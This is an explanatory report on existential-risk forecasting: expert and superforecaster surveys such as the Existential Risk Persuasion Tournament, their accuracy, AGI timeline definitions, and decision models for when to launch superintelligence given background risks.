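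Competition also makes the acceleration harder to measure. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible. If the second is right, withholding the evidence slows the race between developers but also makes its pace harder to judge.

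### From one year of events to the strength of a loop

The events of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence for some links in the proposed loops and almost none for others.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | METR's assessment of one company | Acceleration measured; AI's share inferred |
| Accidents lead companies to pause | OpenAI's stated reasons in August and September | Observed |
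| Pauses slow overall progress | No measured comparison | Inferred |
| Rivalry weakens safety commitments | Anthropic's policy change in February | Observed in one company |
| American haste makes China hurry | No direct evidence in these events | Inferred |
| Faster AI raises nuclear or biological risk | No direct evidence in these events | Inferred |

The last row matters most for the claim that existential risks interact. A company can double its pace of research without making nuclear war more likely. These events are therefore much better evidence about feedback within AI development than about interactions between AI and other existential risks.

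One year of data is too little to show how strong a loop is, even for the observed links, because too many things changed together. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, developers trained better models, changed their methods and spent more on computing, while accidents alarmed the public, governments began talks and Anthropic prepared to sell shares. We also can't compare 2026 with the same year without the Hugging Face attack. Finally, the effects take time to appear. A training run that a company postpones in November may not affect published test scores until the following spring or later.

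There have also been too few rounds to tell whether the loop would die out. In summer 2026, OpenAI went from accident to pause only twice. Suppose each round is on average 0.8 times as large as the one before, so that the loop would die out, but luck and measurement error give the individual ratios a standard deviation of 0.5. An analyst would need about 25 independent rounds to reduce the standard error to 0.1, which would put the average two standard errors below 1. Even 25 rounds would not be enough if the loop's strength changed along the way, as it probably would if AI took over more of the research or governments made pauses compulsory.

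## Surveys and forecasting records: what experts expect and how well they have done

Researchers have so little data on existential risks that most published probabilities are people's judgements. The weight these judgements deserve depends partly on how well the same people have predicted things we can check.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest forecasting tournament on these risks. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later debated with a team from the other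 group.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

The table gives median probabilities of extinction by 2100. The figures for AI come from Rose Hadshar, those for pathogens from Bridget Williams, and those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation). The totals come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

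| Cause of extinction | Experts on that subject | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The very large ratio for pathogens is based on only seven biology experts. The groups were closer on catastrophes. Experts put the chance of one at 12 per cent for AI and 8 per cent for nuclear weapons, while superforecasters put it at about 2 and 4 per cent. For nuclear weapons, the experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but about seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

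Even for nuclear risk, forecasters had few past events to work from in 77 years of history. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events, while others said that no nuclear catastrophe had occurred. By a common statistical rule, 77 years without an event are compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from zero to about 4 per cent (3/77). One team noted that the choice of starting point could change an estimate tenfold or more.

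Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public, people gave risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. A percentage sign may lead people to think of numbers between 1 and 99. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because they were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

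Recruitment may also have affected the results. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and effective altruists worry more than most people about existential risk. The experts were therefore not a representative sample of their fields.

### Few minds changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They consider this puzzling if people were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. As support for the second explanation, they found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were and made extreme forecasts for the distant future, where the risk of an embarrassing score is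 lower, but not for the near future.

Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They had to argue in slow written threads, often with anonymous teammates, and 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. These problems probably contributed, but even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute had them search for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. Such questions had been hard to find in the original tournament, where people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years.

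Hadshar's colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though they disagreed about how likely the risks were.

### How accurate were they?

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than members of the public.

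Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that result and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So forecasters don't always underestimate new technology, and we can't correct their AI forecasts by shifting them all in the same direction.

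Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. They would do much worse if feedback made AI progress accelerate suddenly, which is the case that matters most near a singularity.

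Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions had no detectable relation to their views on long-run risk. A good short-term record therefore gives little reason to favour either the experts' 3 per cent estimate for extinction caused by AI or the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent over the other.

Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088 per cent, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 per cent, though that group contained only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. Their advantage is therefore weak evidence that they are better at predicting the future.

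### Did the questions let risks interact?

Tournament participants gave what Williams calls all-things-considered estimates. Someone who expected an AI race to cause a nuclear war could include that war in their nuclear risk estimate, but readers could not tell how much the race had added. Forecasters listed the effect of advanced AI on nuclear risk among their unresolved uncertainties.

Sorting disasters by cause can also lead to double counting. When forecasters explained how AI might kill everyone, they mentioned bioweapons and nuclear weapons. If an AI system released an engineered virus, one person might count the deaths under AI, another under pathogens, and a third under both.

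Biology experts gave much higher overall risks from pathogens than superforecasters did, but the groups roughly agreed on the risks from specific routes, such as laboratory escapes and bioweapons attacks. Williams suggests that forecasters may have failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates for the routes, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If the experts were thinking of such routes, part of the disagreement was about how risks interact.

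The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens add up to 0.47 per cent, less than half their median of 1 per cent for all causes. This gap could exist even if the risks did not interact, because medians for separate risks do not have to add up to the median for the total. If three people each give a different disaster a 3 per cent chance and consider the other two impossible, the median for each disaster is zero, while the median total is 3 per cent. Causes missing from the list could also explain the gap.

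The institute found that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. This correlation between opinions doesn't show that the risks themselves are linked. If some forecasters were generally more pessimistic than others, it would appear even if the risks were unrelated.

### Asking about one risk given another

A conditional forecast measures coupling more directly. The interviewer asks how likely a disaster is if some event happens, and how likely it is if the event doesn't happen. If the answers are the same, the forecaster sees no link between the event and the disaster.

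The tournament included no conditional questions about human extinction from AI, but a later survey did. Superforecasters who answered the survey had earlier put the probability of such extinction by 2100 at 0.225 per cent. Assuming that AGI arrived by 2070, they put it at 1 per cent, which Hadshar notes is more than four times as high. AI experts' estimate rose from 2 to 6 per cent under the same assumption.

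That comparison is flawed because, by Hadshar's own account, the follow-up question was about human extinction and did not specify that AI had to cause it. The tournament's medians for extinction from all causes were also 1 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per cent for experts. If people took the wording literally, their answers may show no effect of AGI at all. Most of them probably had AI in mind, but a survey meant to measure coupling must change only the condition between questions.

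For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked for new estimates conditional on 13 possible AI capabilities and on several safeguards.

| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
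|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same influenza capability, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

One safeguard would require AI developers to keep their models proprietary and protect them against misuse. The other would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts expected the two together to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the influenza capability had added. They therefore thought that AI could greatly increase the risk of a pandemic, but that governments and companies could prevent most of the increase.

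These figures may overstate how much the capability would add to the risk. An expert who hears that AI has matched the virologists by early 2026 also learns that AI is advancing quickly, and may expect other dangerous abilities to follow. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent may therefore reflect those expectations as well as the effect of the capability. To separate the two, researchers could ask experts to imagine that AI matched the virologists while its other abilities developed as they had already expected.

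Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey. To be consistent with the conditional forecast, the median expert should then have raised the estimate for 2028 fivefold.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters to predict the result of the novice biology trial, in which AI did not significantly help beginners finish the core laboratory tasks. Superforecasters predicted the results better than biosecurity and virology experts did, and most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of an outbreak. According to the institute, the estimates also fell into a much narrower range once forecasters had seen the results and each other's forecasts. In the persuasion tournament, by contrast, months of argument changed little. A shared experiment may persuade people better than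 debate does, but these forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts together, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that applied the same method to AI research. METR and the institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress, and how much society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are enough to find points of disagreement but too few for a precise estimate. Forecasters could also apply the method to the Taiwan scenario by estimating the risk of nuclear war in a given year with and without an apparent AI breakthrough in China.

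### Dates for AGI

Forecasts of when AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters define the event differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026, it asked them when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

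Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist considered only 80 per cent likely. An expert with these views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75 per cent in 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057 or 2058. News reports that say "experts expect AGI by 2050" give a date seven or eight years earlier than these forecasts imply.

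Predicting what a panel will agree on is also different from predicting AGI. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to revise its report on another of the panel's questions after critics, including titotal, pointed out this kind of confusion.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much wording can matter. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for machines that could fully automate every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see why the second should take another 69 years. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* takes the gap as a sign that the experts weren't thinking carefully. They may also have pictured different things, such as a laboratory demonstration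 in one case and a world without human surgeons in the other. Both explanations are reasons not to put much confidence in either date.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts an earlier milestone it calls an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. An Automated Coder could arrive years before an AI that meets the panel's definition, because it doesn't need to be able to do the work of a lawyer or an accountant.

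Toby Ord uses a more demanding definition of "transformative AI". It must be able to take over the world, and science and technology must be advancing twice as fast as before. In July 2026 his median was 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from about three years away to more than a century away. He expects a more dramatic event than the panel does, and sooner, so differing definitions can't explain all of the spread in forecasts.

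### Revisions

Three of the AI Futures forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their AGI dates later during 2025, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made its dates slightly earlier again and reported somewhat more confidence in them, because the model and the evidence had improved.

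A competent forecaster may move her predicted date earlier one year and later the next. If she could tell that next year's evidence would make her choose an earlier date, she should choose it now. Good forecasts therefore change in directions that the forecaster could not have predicted. A long series of revisions in the same direction is more worrying, because it suggests that she keeps underreacting to evidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how its author noticed a pattern in past revisions and took it as a reason to update immediately.

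A survey's average can change just because different people answered. The institute avoided this problem by asking 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be in 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale where electricity is about an 8 and agriculture about a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the people who answered both surveys moved by no more than one point, so individual opinions were fairly stable during a year of rapid AI progress.

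### Forecasting over decades

The panel has already had trouble with short-term forecasts. In the spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and their median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress they had expected over eight months had appeared within three weeks.

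Experts also gave a median date of 2030 for the horizon to reach eight hours, and superforecasters gave 2028. That is about 1.4 doublings from the May figure. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days, METR's average since 2019 for tasks at 50 per cent success, it would reach eight hours by early 2027. The experts must have expected a sharp slowdown or answered without doing this calculation.

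These errors concern months, while AGI forecasts concern decades. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a 2022 proposal by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, explains why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. Feedback comes too slowly for people to learn from it, and short-term events that reveal much about the long term are hard to find.

Very few studies have scored forecasts over decades. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts people made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where expertise had not helped even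 in the short run.

This shows that knowledge can still help with forecasts 25 years ahead, but the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. For example, most countries that lack nuclear weapons in one decade also lack them in the next. AI has changed much faster, and in the tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The study gives no strong reason to expect that AI specialists can predict decades ahead when AGI will arrive.

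### Ord's 14 mistakes

In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord listed 14 mistakes he often sees in discussions of AGI timelines. Some people assume that AI research is just programming, or just "hill-climbing", which means making small changes and keeping the ones that work. If progress also needs rare new ideas, an AI that writes excellent code may not speed it up much.

Ord also warns against treating the current benchmark as the last one, extending a trend that has no clear finish line, and assuming that inputs such as computing power will keep growing at the same rate. Even if METR's time horizon grew exactly as predicted, nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI. Companies could expand their computing quickly at first by diverting existing chips to AI, but they can do that only once.

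People also make mistakes about what AI can do. They trust a model because it seems impressive, assume that all capabilities will arrive together, treat the date when something *could* happen as the date when it *will*, and confuse intelligence with capability. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would still start in an entry-level job. He guesses that it could need six months to 20 years to gain the experience for senior work, depending on the job.

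Readers of forecasts make mistakes too. They compare forecasts that use the same word for different events, ignore the range around the median, and dismiss experts who disagree. When making decisions, people treat uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual, or choose a plan that minimises regret instead of one that does the most good.

Most of the mistakes about research, trends and capabilities make AGI look closer than it is. But people have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, which suggests an error in the other direction. Both could be true, since AI might pass every test early and still need decades before it can run a company. But Ord's argument gets weaker each time AI acquires a skill that was supposed to be the obstacle. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled also suggests that help with programming and experiments may speed up research as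 a whole, although AI's share of that gain is uncertain. Nobody has tested whether people who avoid these mistakes make better forecasts.

### What disagreement and agreement can prove

Forecasters can disagree about a predictable event. If one passenger has this year's railway timetable and another has last year's, they may disagree about when the train leaves, even though the current timetable gives the right time. The 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent estimates of AI risk might similarly reflect different information or different habits of reasoning. To show that nobody could do better, researchers would have to show that forecasts don't improve with more information, better methods or a shorter time horizon.

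Agreement between forecasters proves even less than it seems to, because they often share sources and assumptions. Suppose *n* people each make an error with standard deviation *σ*, and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The standard deviation of the error in their average forecast is

*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

Averaging forecasts reduces error much less when forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 people have independent errors of 10 years, the error in their average is one year. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it is about seven years, and adding a thousand more people would hardly reduce it. The panel's experts and superforecasters agreed to within six minutes about AI's time horizon at the end of 2026, but both groups were surprised within weeks. Their dates for AGI are three years apart, and that agreement is no better evidence that either date is right.

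Large samples can make this problem harder to notice. One commenter on the tournament's results remarked on how narrow the 95 per cent intervals around the medians were. Another replied that the intervals showed what the typical person in each group would forecast, not how uncertain that person was about the future.

The tournament will provide another test in 2030, when more of its questions resolve. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

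## Planning without a date: what decision models recommend

Governments and donors can't wait for forecasters to agree on when transformative AI will arrive, because the disagreement will probably last until it does. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that they should plan for the whole range of credible dates instead of choosing the most likely one.

Even people known for predicting early dates give wide ranges. Ord breaks down one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term. Kokotajlo gives AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that, and 24 per cent later. His median year, 2030, falls in the next term, so a plan that works only if such AI arrives in that term would have about a 65 per cent chance of failing.

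Suppose a foundation has $100 million for work that helps only if it is funded in the period when AI arrives, and that quadrupling the money doubles the benefit. If the foundation saves everything for the next presidential term, it will have no money available if AI arrives in 2028 or 2035. If the full $100 million yields 10 units of benefit when spent in the right period, this plan yields 3.5 units on average. Setting aside $25 million for each of the four periods yields 5 units whenever AI arrives.

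If AI arrives late, political and industrial conditions will also have changed. Ord points out that by 2035, American export controls may have led China to build a strong chip industry, China may have invaded Taiwan, and other companies may lead the field. Plans that depend on today's president or today's leading laboratories would then be much less useful.

### Early work and late work

Ord considered whether he still had time to write another book. He thinks a book takes about five years to have much effect, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving sooner. The book would therefore keep about 80 per cent of its expected value, or less than half under Kokotajlo's forecast. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early. This is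 because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

Twelve years earlier, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) explained why the same work can be worth more at one time than another. People see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that the danger lay elsewhere or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought this could make such specific research worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth if done later.

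Other work benefits from an early start. Recruiting people brings in more labour later, training is useful for a whole career, and a change of direction does more good the sooner it happens. Some research also requires a long series of steps that extra people can't speed up. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on recruitment, skills and strategy, and more of the following decades on specific risks.

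That advice relied on a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI in about 2040, while the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. Ord's reasoning implies that the balance should now have moved towards direct work, since the decade is over and AI systems worth studying exist.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) makes a more general case for early work. All else being equal, it favors earlier work and work on risks that might come early, because we don't know when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably help later.

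Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI arrives after 1,000 person-years of safety work and an 80 per cent chance that it arrives after 10,000. If an extra person-year does a tenth as much good once ten times as much work exists, a person-year aimed at the early case has 2.5 times the expected value of one aimed at the late case, even though the early case is only a quarter as likely. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* suggests on similar grounds that people may be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon.

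In this example, the advantage disappears once people have put 2,500 person-years into the early case, so advice that was right in 2015 can become wrong once enough people follow it. Ord still wants governments and universities to prepare more for early AI, but he suspects that AI risk specialists may already have moved from hedging against it to betting on it.

### Should donors save their money?

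Donors face the same question about money, except that they can invest it while they wait. According to *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 podcast from the research group Forethought, a large donor who invests with transformative AI in mind could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100. AI workers could then do the jobs that charities now struggle to fill. The speakers, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, also discussed reasons to doubt that donors should wait. Donors' values may change in the meantime, and good philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that AI labour cannot speed up.

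Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving about 5 per cent of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund argues for 30 to 50 per cent, mainly because other future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow too. Someone who gives $1 billion today might supply half of the year's funding. If they wait until it becomes $10 billion, other donors might be giving a trillion dollars a year, and the $10 billion would be only about 1 per cent of the total.

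This is a good reply if a donation's effect depends on its share of all giving, which is roughly true when donors compete for the same few projects. It is weaker if AI workers create enough good projects to absorb a trillion dollars. Manifund also argues that organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust. MacAskill would find this argument harder to answer because he shares the worry about real-world learning.

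The interaction between risks is another reason to spend some money early. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that the risks of nuclear war and pandemics rise close to AGI, so donors should pay for resilience well before then, for instance by testing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Savings in AI shares could also collapse during a war over Taiwan, when such resilience would be most useful.

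*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses a mathematical model in which a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence. The best schedule maximises the chance that AGI goes well. Real donors control only part of the money and react to each other, so the best schedule for a single funder may be wrong for an individual donor.

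### State risks and step risks

The timing of AI may matter more than the timing of donations. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war while countries keep large arsenals, lasts as long as the condition that causes it. A step risk comes from going through a transition, such as launching the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence prolongs exposure to state risks, but may reduce the step risk if people use the time to prepare.

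Suppose humanity could launch a superintelligence now with a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and that safety research halves this risk with every ten years of delay. Let *b* be the background existential risk per year from everything else, and suppose that a successful launch ends it. After a delay of *T* years, the chance of getting through both dangers is

(1 − *r*(*T*)) e^(−*bT*), where *r*(*T*) = 0.1 × 2^(−*T*/10)

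Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than *b*. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when

*r*(*T*) = *b* / (*b* + 0.069)

where 0.069 is the yearly rate at which the AI risk declines. If *r* is already below this level, it is best to launch at once.

| Background risk per year | Best delay | Survival if launched now | Survival after 6 years' delay | Survival after 28 years' delay |
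|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28 years | 90.0% | 92.8% | 95.8% |
| 0.5% | 6 years | 90.0% | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| 1% | none | 90.0% | 88.0% | 74.5% |

The best delay depends heavily on the annual risk from threats such as nuclear weapons and pathogens, which nobody knows well. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' median extinction risks from these two threats add up to about 0.02 per cent a year, which would make the best delay about 51 years. The superforecasters' figures would make it about 93 years. Both delays are too long if the forecasters underestimated those risks, or if civilisation could permanently lose its potential without going extinct.

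Even with the best delay, the AI risk at launch is 1.4 per cent in the first row and 6.7 per cent in the second. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was similarly surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### How coupling changes the best delay

The calculation so far keeps *b* the same whether people launch or wait, regardless of the AI systems they already have. If existing AI helps people make bioweapons or makes governments readier to fight, it could raise *b* from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The best delay then falls from 28 years to 6. If *b* starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every seven years as AI spreads, the best delay is about 12 years.

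A pause could have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI race keeps the background risk at 0.5 per cent, and a verified agreement to pause reduces the rivalry enough to lower it to 0.1 per cent. The best delay then rises from 6 years to 28, so an analyst who ignored this effect would recommend ending the pause 22 years too early. But an agreement that led countries to accuse each other of cheating could raise the background risk, in which case it would be worth keeping for less time or not at all.

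A pause might also slow safety research by leaving researchers with only older systems to study. If AI risk halved every 20 years instead of every ten, the best delay would be about 37 years at a background risk of 0.1 per cent and zero at 0.5 per cent. Slower safety research can therefore lengthen the best delay when background risk is low and eliminate it when background risk is high.

The assumption that success ends all other risks also favours an early launch. If superintelligence removed only half of a background risk of 0.5 per cent, the best delay would be about 15 years instead of 6.

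McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares the same two dangers, using Ord's estimates for the risks other than AI. Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that this chance falls by about one percentage point for each year the launch is delayed. If those were the only risks, each year of waiting would reduce AI risk by about 300 times as much as it added to the other risks.

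The case for developing superintelligence quickly rests on the risks from other new technologies. McAleese combines Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers into a risk of about 8 per cent over the century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. Spread evenly, this is about 0.09 per cent a year. But these are mostly step risks, which arise when a technology is introduced, so they may cluster in time. An aligned superintelligence would help most if it arrived before the cluster.

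Readers objected to the assumption that AI risk falls at a constant rate, because going from 2 to 1 per cent is probably much harder than going from 50 to 49. McAleese had expected that more researchers, studying systems ever closer to the dangerous ones, would offset diminishing returns, but later accepted that this assumption might underestimate the diminishing returns.

The best delay depends heavily on how AI risk declines with further work. If the risk falls in a straight line from 50 per cent to zero, the best delay is 50 years whether the background risk is 0.1 or 1 per cent a year. If each year of work instead removes 2 per cent of the remaining AI risk, the first year's progress is the same, but the best delay is about 118 years at the lower background risk and 20 years at the higher one. Nobody has measured this curve, so a policy that depends on its shape decades ahead has little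 support.

### Bostrom's argument for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a very different answer because he counts the interests of people alive today, who on average have about 40 years left. A successful superintelligence might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent.

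Each year of delay costs far more in his calculation because people keep dying of age and disease. If AI risk starts at *p* and declines at a rate *k*, his best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*k*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ is today's death rate, 1/40 a year, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. With AI risk that halves every ten years, it is best to launch at once unless the initial risk is above about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent, the best delay is just under ten years. To maximise humanity's chance of survival with a background risk of 0.1 per cent, it would be about 51 years.

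These answers use the same facts about AI but value different things. Ageing kills individuals without ending humanity, so it is a large loss for Bostrom but doesn't count in an estimate of existential risk. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, and in its introduction he explains that he left the goal of minimising existential risk for later work. His short delays therefore don't answer when superintelligence would be safest for humanity's future.

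Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent. The criticism is fair for some of the scenarios, where Bostrom's model favours reaching AGI sooner than the default. But in many scenarios Bostrom also finds it best to pause for months or a few years after AGI exists and before deploying it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system and might make fast progress on safety at first. If Bostrom is right, a year's pause just before deployment would improve safety more than a year's pause now.

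Bostrom also considers the possibility that AI close to AGI could spread bioweapons or bring on a major war, which would make a long pause at that stage more dangerous. If the death rate doubles from then on, he finds that the best pauses get only somewhat shorter. A larger increase would shorten them more.

### Signposts instead of dates

Robust decision-making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, looks for plans that do acceptably well under many different assumptions. In the table above, a six-year delay is never more than 3 percentage points worse than the best option in the same row. Launching now can be 5.8 points worse, and waiting 28 years can be 15.5 points worse.

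The plan with the smallest possible shortfall isn't always the best on average. Someone who is more than about 75 per cent confident that the background risk is 0.1 per cent, and who splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two values, would do better on average by waiting 28 years. A planner who can change course does better still. If she learns the true background risk after waiting six years, she can continue to year 28 in the first row and launch immediately in the others.

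Planners call this approach adaptive pathways. They prepare several courses of action and agree on signposts, observable events or measurements that trigger a change of plan. Britain's Environment Agency has used adaptive pathways to protect London from tidal flooding since 2012, when it adopted the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. Under the plan, major works, such as higher river walls and a new barrier, depend on sea level and other indicators the agency monitors. When the agency revised the plan in 2023, it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

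This shows that an institution can revise its dates as evidence comes in, though London has not yet had to make the largest decision, about replacing the barrier. Sea level is also an easy case because it rises by millimetres a year and tide gauges measure it directly.

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. In one version of his model, developers consider it equally likely that a new system's risk of catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. They test it repeatedly as they make it safer, and the chance of failing each test equals the risk at that point. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, with no fixed launch date.

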